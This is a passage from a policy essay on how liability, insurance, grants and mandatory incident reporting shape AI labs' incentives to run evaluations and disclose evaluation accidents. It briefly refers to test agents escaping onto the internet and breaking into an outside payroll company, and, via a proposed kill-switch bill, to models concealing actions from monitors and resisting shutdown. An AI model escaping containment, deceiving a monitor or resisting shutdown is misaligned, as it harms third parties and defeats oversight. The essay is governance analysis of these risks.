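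Charging for harm also stops tests that aren't worth running. If a lab would learn something worth $300,000 by repeating an exercise, and nobody else would learn anything, an expected harm of $1 million is a good reason not to repeat it. Accidents reduce testing too. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

The tests most at risk are those whose results mainly help other people. In an Institute for Law & AI post, a writer who wants liability at the centre of AI governance concedes that it can't solve this problem, because making a lab pay for harm doesn't reward it for safety research that its competitors use for free.

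### Compel the test, pay for it, or charge for the alternatives

A government could require the test. The EU's AI Act already obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. In the US, a 2025 Senate bill described in Legisletter's *S. 2938* would set up a government programme with classified evaluations, outside assessments and reports to developers. If the test were required, the lab in the example would treat its $1 million loss as a cost of releasing the model. But legislators can require only the tests they have thought of, and a reluctant lab will look for the cheapest version that meets the requirement.

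A subsidy leaves the lab more freedom. A grant of $1.5 million would turn its $1 million loss into a $500,000 gain. The grant should be a fixed sum for the test, because if the government paid the premium, the lab would have no reason to lower it. But officials don't know which tests a lab would have run anyway, so they would also pay for many of those.

Charging for every risky use of a model, including training and internal work, can make testing save the lab money. Suppose a lab will use a new model to write its own code whether or not it tests the model first. An insurer charges $9 million a year to cover that use if nobody has tested the model, and $5 million if the lab has tested it and fixed the problems it found. The test costs the lab $1 million and cuts this premium by $4 million, so the lab gains $3 million by running it. If only evaluations carried a charge, the lab would pay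 no premium for using the untested model, and the test would not produce this saving.

This last approach is the best place to start. Labs would pay more for staying ignorant about their agents, and they would gain nothing by relabelling a test as training. Grants could then fund tests that mostly produce public knowledge.

Ramakrishnan would instead let judges limit negligence liability where an activity benefits outsiders, and he accepts that this may leave some injured people without compensation. That seems a poor approach for evaluations, because the payroll company would bear the losses from a test that benefits everyone else. A modest grant could let the test go ahead and leave the company's claim intact.

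### The incentive not to look

A company with a dangerous product already has commercial reasons not to study the danger too closely, and Ramakrishnan argues that liability strengthens them. A thorough internal investigation may help the company show that it took reasonable care, but it also gives a plaintiff's lawyer evidence that the company caused the harm and knew about the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Regulators in other dangerous industries counter this by requiring tests and disclosure. He thinks the problem is especially serious for AI because the labs have so much of the expertise needed to understand the risks.

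Strict liability would solve this only partly, in his view. Evidence of bad conduct would still increase what juries award, and evidence of causation would become even more damaging to the company. He compares a developer that offers a model through its own servers, which can log how people use it, with one that publishes the model for anyone to download. Publishing can be riskier, yet it makes it harder for victims of misuse to prove which model harmed them. A jury can hold that riskier choice against the developer under negligence, but does not need to consider it under strict liability. The equivalent in evaluations would be a lab that deletes its transcripts after a week.

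Labs can have a large financial incentive not to disclose damage. Suppose a lab suspects that its agent did $10 million of damage to a company that hasn't noticed, and there is a 10% chance that the company will find out and win in court if the lab says nothing. The lab would pay $1 million on average if it stayed silent, compared with $10 million if it told the company.

One reply is that lawsuits bring out information, because plaintiffs who must prove negligence investigate the defendant's decisions. Ramakrishnan gives some weight to this. For example, the family in a suit over a teenager's suicide alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. But that family knew it had suffered a loss, and a company can't sue over a break-in it doesn't know about.

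A better response is to make staying silent cost more. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider extra damages when a developer failed to disclose a harm or didn't take reasonable steps to discover it. In the example, the total award would have to exceed ten times the loss before disclosure became cheaper than silence. In general, it must exceed 1/*p* times the loss, where *p* is the chance that the harm comes to light even if the developer stays silent. If an outside auditor read enough transcripts to raise *p* to 50%, an award of just over twice the loss would be enough.

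Ramakrishnan also proposes penalties for developers that don't employ independent investigators. He doubts that any of these changes would be enough, and wants the law to require labs to investigate risks in advance while outsiders check their work. His view fits the arithmetic, since a better search is more plausible in practice than a penalty of ten times the loss.

### What Anthropic's review shows about the argument

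Anthropic searched for accidents without being legally ordered to, told victims who hadn't noticed anything, published its findings and encouraged other labs to do the same. A lab that cared only about its legal costs would have done none of this. Ramakrishnan accepts that such cases can occur, but warns against assuming that AI companies are much more altruistic than other manufacturers of dangerous products.

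The rest of the labs' record is less reassuring. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. Google did not disclose its accidents until a newspaper asked about them, and OpenAI told California's investigators about far more incidents than it had made public.

Anthropic also faced fairly weak liability, because courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss. If the law had guaranteed $5 million to each of the three organisations, the July review would have cost the company another $15 million. Anthropic could easily afford that and probably valued its reputation more, so a stronger rule might not have deterred this review. But it could easily deter an evaluator with $3 million from starting one. Despite Anthropic's good intentions, its search missed the January intrusion.

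### How insurance changes what a lab reveals

An insurer wants to know about accidents. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on California's draft AI report point out that insurance rewards accurate measurement of risk. But what a lab tells its insurer is normally private, and several features of a policy can discourage the lab from telling anyone else.

Under many claims-made policies, a lab can report an incident before anyone sues, and any later claim then falls under the policy in force when the lab made the report. This gives the lab a reason to search its transcripts before the policy expires. However, liability policies commonly forbid the policyholder from admitting fault or promising payment without the insurer's consent, so a cautious lawyer could advise the lab to delay warning the payroll company. The policy should state that a factual warning to a bystander never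 endangers cover.

A lab buying its first policy has an incentive to buy it before searching its past tests for incidents, because insurers usually exclude incidents the buyer knew about when cover began. An insurer could encourage a prompt search by covering past tests on condition that the lab finishes searching them within, say, 60 days of the start date.

A lab may have reason to hide even an insured loss, because reporting it could raise premiums at renewal by more than the loss itself. Drivers make the same calculation when they pay to fix a small dent instead of filing a claim. If reporting a $2 million accident added 25% to the illustrative $6.4 million premium for three years, the lab would pay an extra $4.8 million.

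### When lawyers run the investigation

The best evidence on secrecy comes from cyber insurance. *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) reports that companies that suspect a break-in increasingly call a lawyer before they call a security firm or their insurer. This lawyer, often called a breach coach, then coordinates the response. Companies do this partly because legal privilege can stop an opponent in court from demanding confidential legal advice or material that a lawyer commissioned to prepare for a lawsuit.

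Drawing on interviews with lawyers and with security and insurance professionals, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, trace lawyers' dominant role partly to this supposed ability to keep findings confidential. Some lawyers admitted trying to prevent reports that showed glaring weaknesses, such as reports that marked them in red (FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*). Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Lost*, found that lawyers directing a response often advised technical investigators not to write formal reports. Without a report, a company has less to learn from, but interviews can't show how often this makes the next break-in more likely.

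Legal privilege would not normally let an AI lab withhold the original transcripts, because it protects communications and legal work, not facts that existed before a lawyer was involved. But a lawyer could prevent the lab from analyzing them. The transcripts are of little use to a victim unless someone searches hundreds of thousands of runs and records which ones reached a real company.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling major claims. The lab would then have a strong reason to finish the investigation, though its lawyers would worry about who might see the report next. To address that worry, Schwarcz and his co-authors propose a special privilege for incident response that a company couldn't lose by sharing its findings. As Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) explains, the privilege wouldn't cover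 security measures from before the incident. After an evaluation accident, it could protect a frank report on what went wrong, while a bystander could still obtain the transcripts, the ignored alerts and records of the decision to resume testing.

### Credits and confidential databases

Insurers could encourage reporting by giving labs a discount for completing a search for incidents, whatever it finds, and by waiving the renewal surcharge for accidents that a lab discovers and reports itself. This makes more sense than a discount for each reported incident, which would give the most to the lab with the most accidents. In the earlier example, the waiver would save the lab $4.8 million. But a rival insurer could still charge more once it saw the accident on an application form, so the waiver would need to last several years or apply across the market.

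Trout and colleagues also want insurers to pool their incident records, and propose a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST. Their model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and near misses. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish the people who sent them, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

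A similar database could collect near misses, such as an unplanned internet connection that no agent used. These are common enough to learn from and leave no victim to compensate. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier labs. Once an agent has entered someone's systems, an anonymous report isn't enough, because the owner needs to know about it to change its passwords.

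### Mandatory reports, and a bill that leaves out tests

Severe incidents need a mandatory reporting rule, and Trout and colleagues support one. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that without such a rule for most cyber incidents, companies kept them quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Insurers at first sold mainly data-breach cover because state laws required companies to report those breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff think regulators wasted about 20 years waiting for the private sector to collect data on other incidents.

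Penalties for failing to disclose have to be large enough to deter labs from withholding information. Schwarcz and Wolff praise California's S.B. 53, which requires large developers to report on risks and safeguards, but the law caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A lab could accept a penalty of that size to avoid a $4.8 million rise in its premiums.

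Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about them, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. The incidents include loss of control, a model concealing its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Companies would have to report them only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

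The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face accident and wanted reports "so we actually learn from failures", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. But an identical accident wouldn't appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The definition that limits those powers also limits the reporting duty. Timing probably explains the mismatch. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) suggests that the bill was drafted before the break-in became public, and the posted text is dated 13 July.

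A regulator could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which hardly describes an agent loose on the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that ExploitGym fits that term. As of late November, the exclusion was still in the text and the bill was in committee, although Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the session (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

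Some exclusion makes sense because labs deliberately test whether models will resist shutdown or deceive a monitor, and having to report every such result would overload the department and discourage the tests. A better definition would exempt whatever stays inside the test and require a report whenever an agent, including an unreleased model, affects an outside system or person without consent. The bill also needs a duty to tell the victim, since it exempts companies' nonpublic reports from freedom-of-information laws and nobody else would have to pass on the warning.

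State reporting rules could fill some of the gap, but the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from adding incident-reporting obligations. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Trahan's November revision would leave in place state laws that are more protective.

### Would no-fault payment help?

If a lab owes a bystander's costs whether or not it was careless, an internal report revealing carelessness hurts the lab less. Ramakrishnan's doubts about strict liability apply less here because companies don't receive damages for pain and suffering, and a law could rule out punitive damages for a lab that disclosed the accident promptly.

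No-fault payment still gives the lab a reason not to look for accidents, so the amount it pays should depend on who finds them. A lab that warned the payroll company within three days of discovering the break-in would pay the company's actual costs. If the company or an auditor found the break-in first, and the lab had failed to make a reasonable search, the lab would pay a multiple of those costs. With regular outside audits, two or three times the costs might be enough.

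### Would small evaluators survive?

CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. An evaluator with $3 million could not pay the $5 million premium in the example, and a firm with $1 million in annual revenue would spend a tenth of it on even a $100,000 audit. If only one or two large evaluators could afford the coverage, more labs would rely on the same one, and a single misconfiguration could affect all of them.

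If the lab provided the cover, as under the bond proposal, evaluators would not have to pay for it, but they would depend more on the lab. Independent evaluators already rely on labs for access to their models. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives them strong reasons to avoid offending the labs, and that former lab employees founded many of the leading evaluators. A lab that also supplied their insurance could drop an evaluator that criticized it and blame the underwriter for the decision.

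A lab should therefore have to extend its cover on the same terms to any evaluator accredited by an independent body. For work that labs don't want done, a government could run a sealed test facility under a single policy and let small evaluators use it. Small firms should not be exempt, because an escaped agent does the same damage whoever was running the test.
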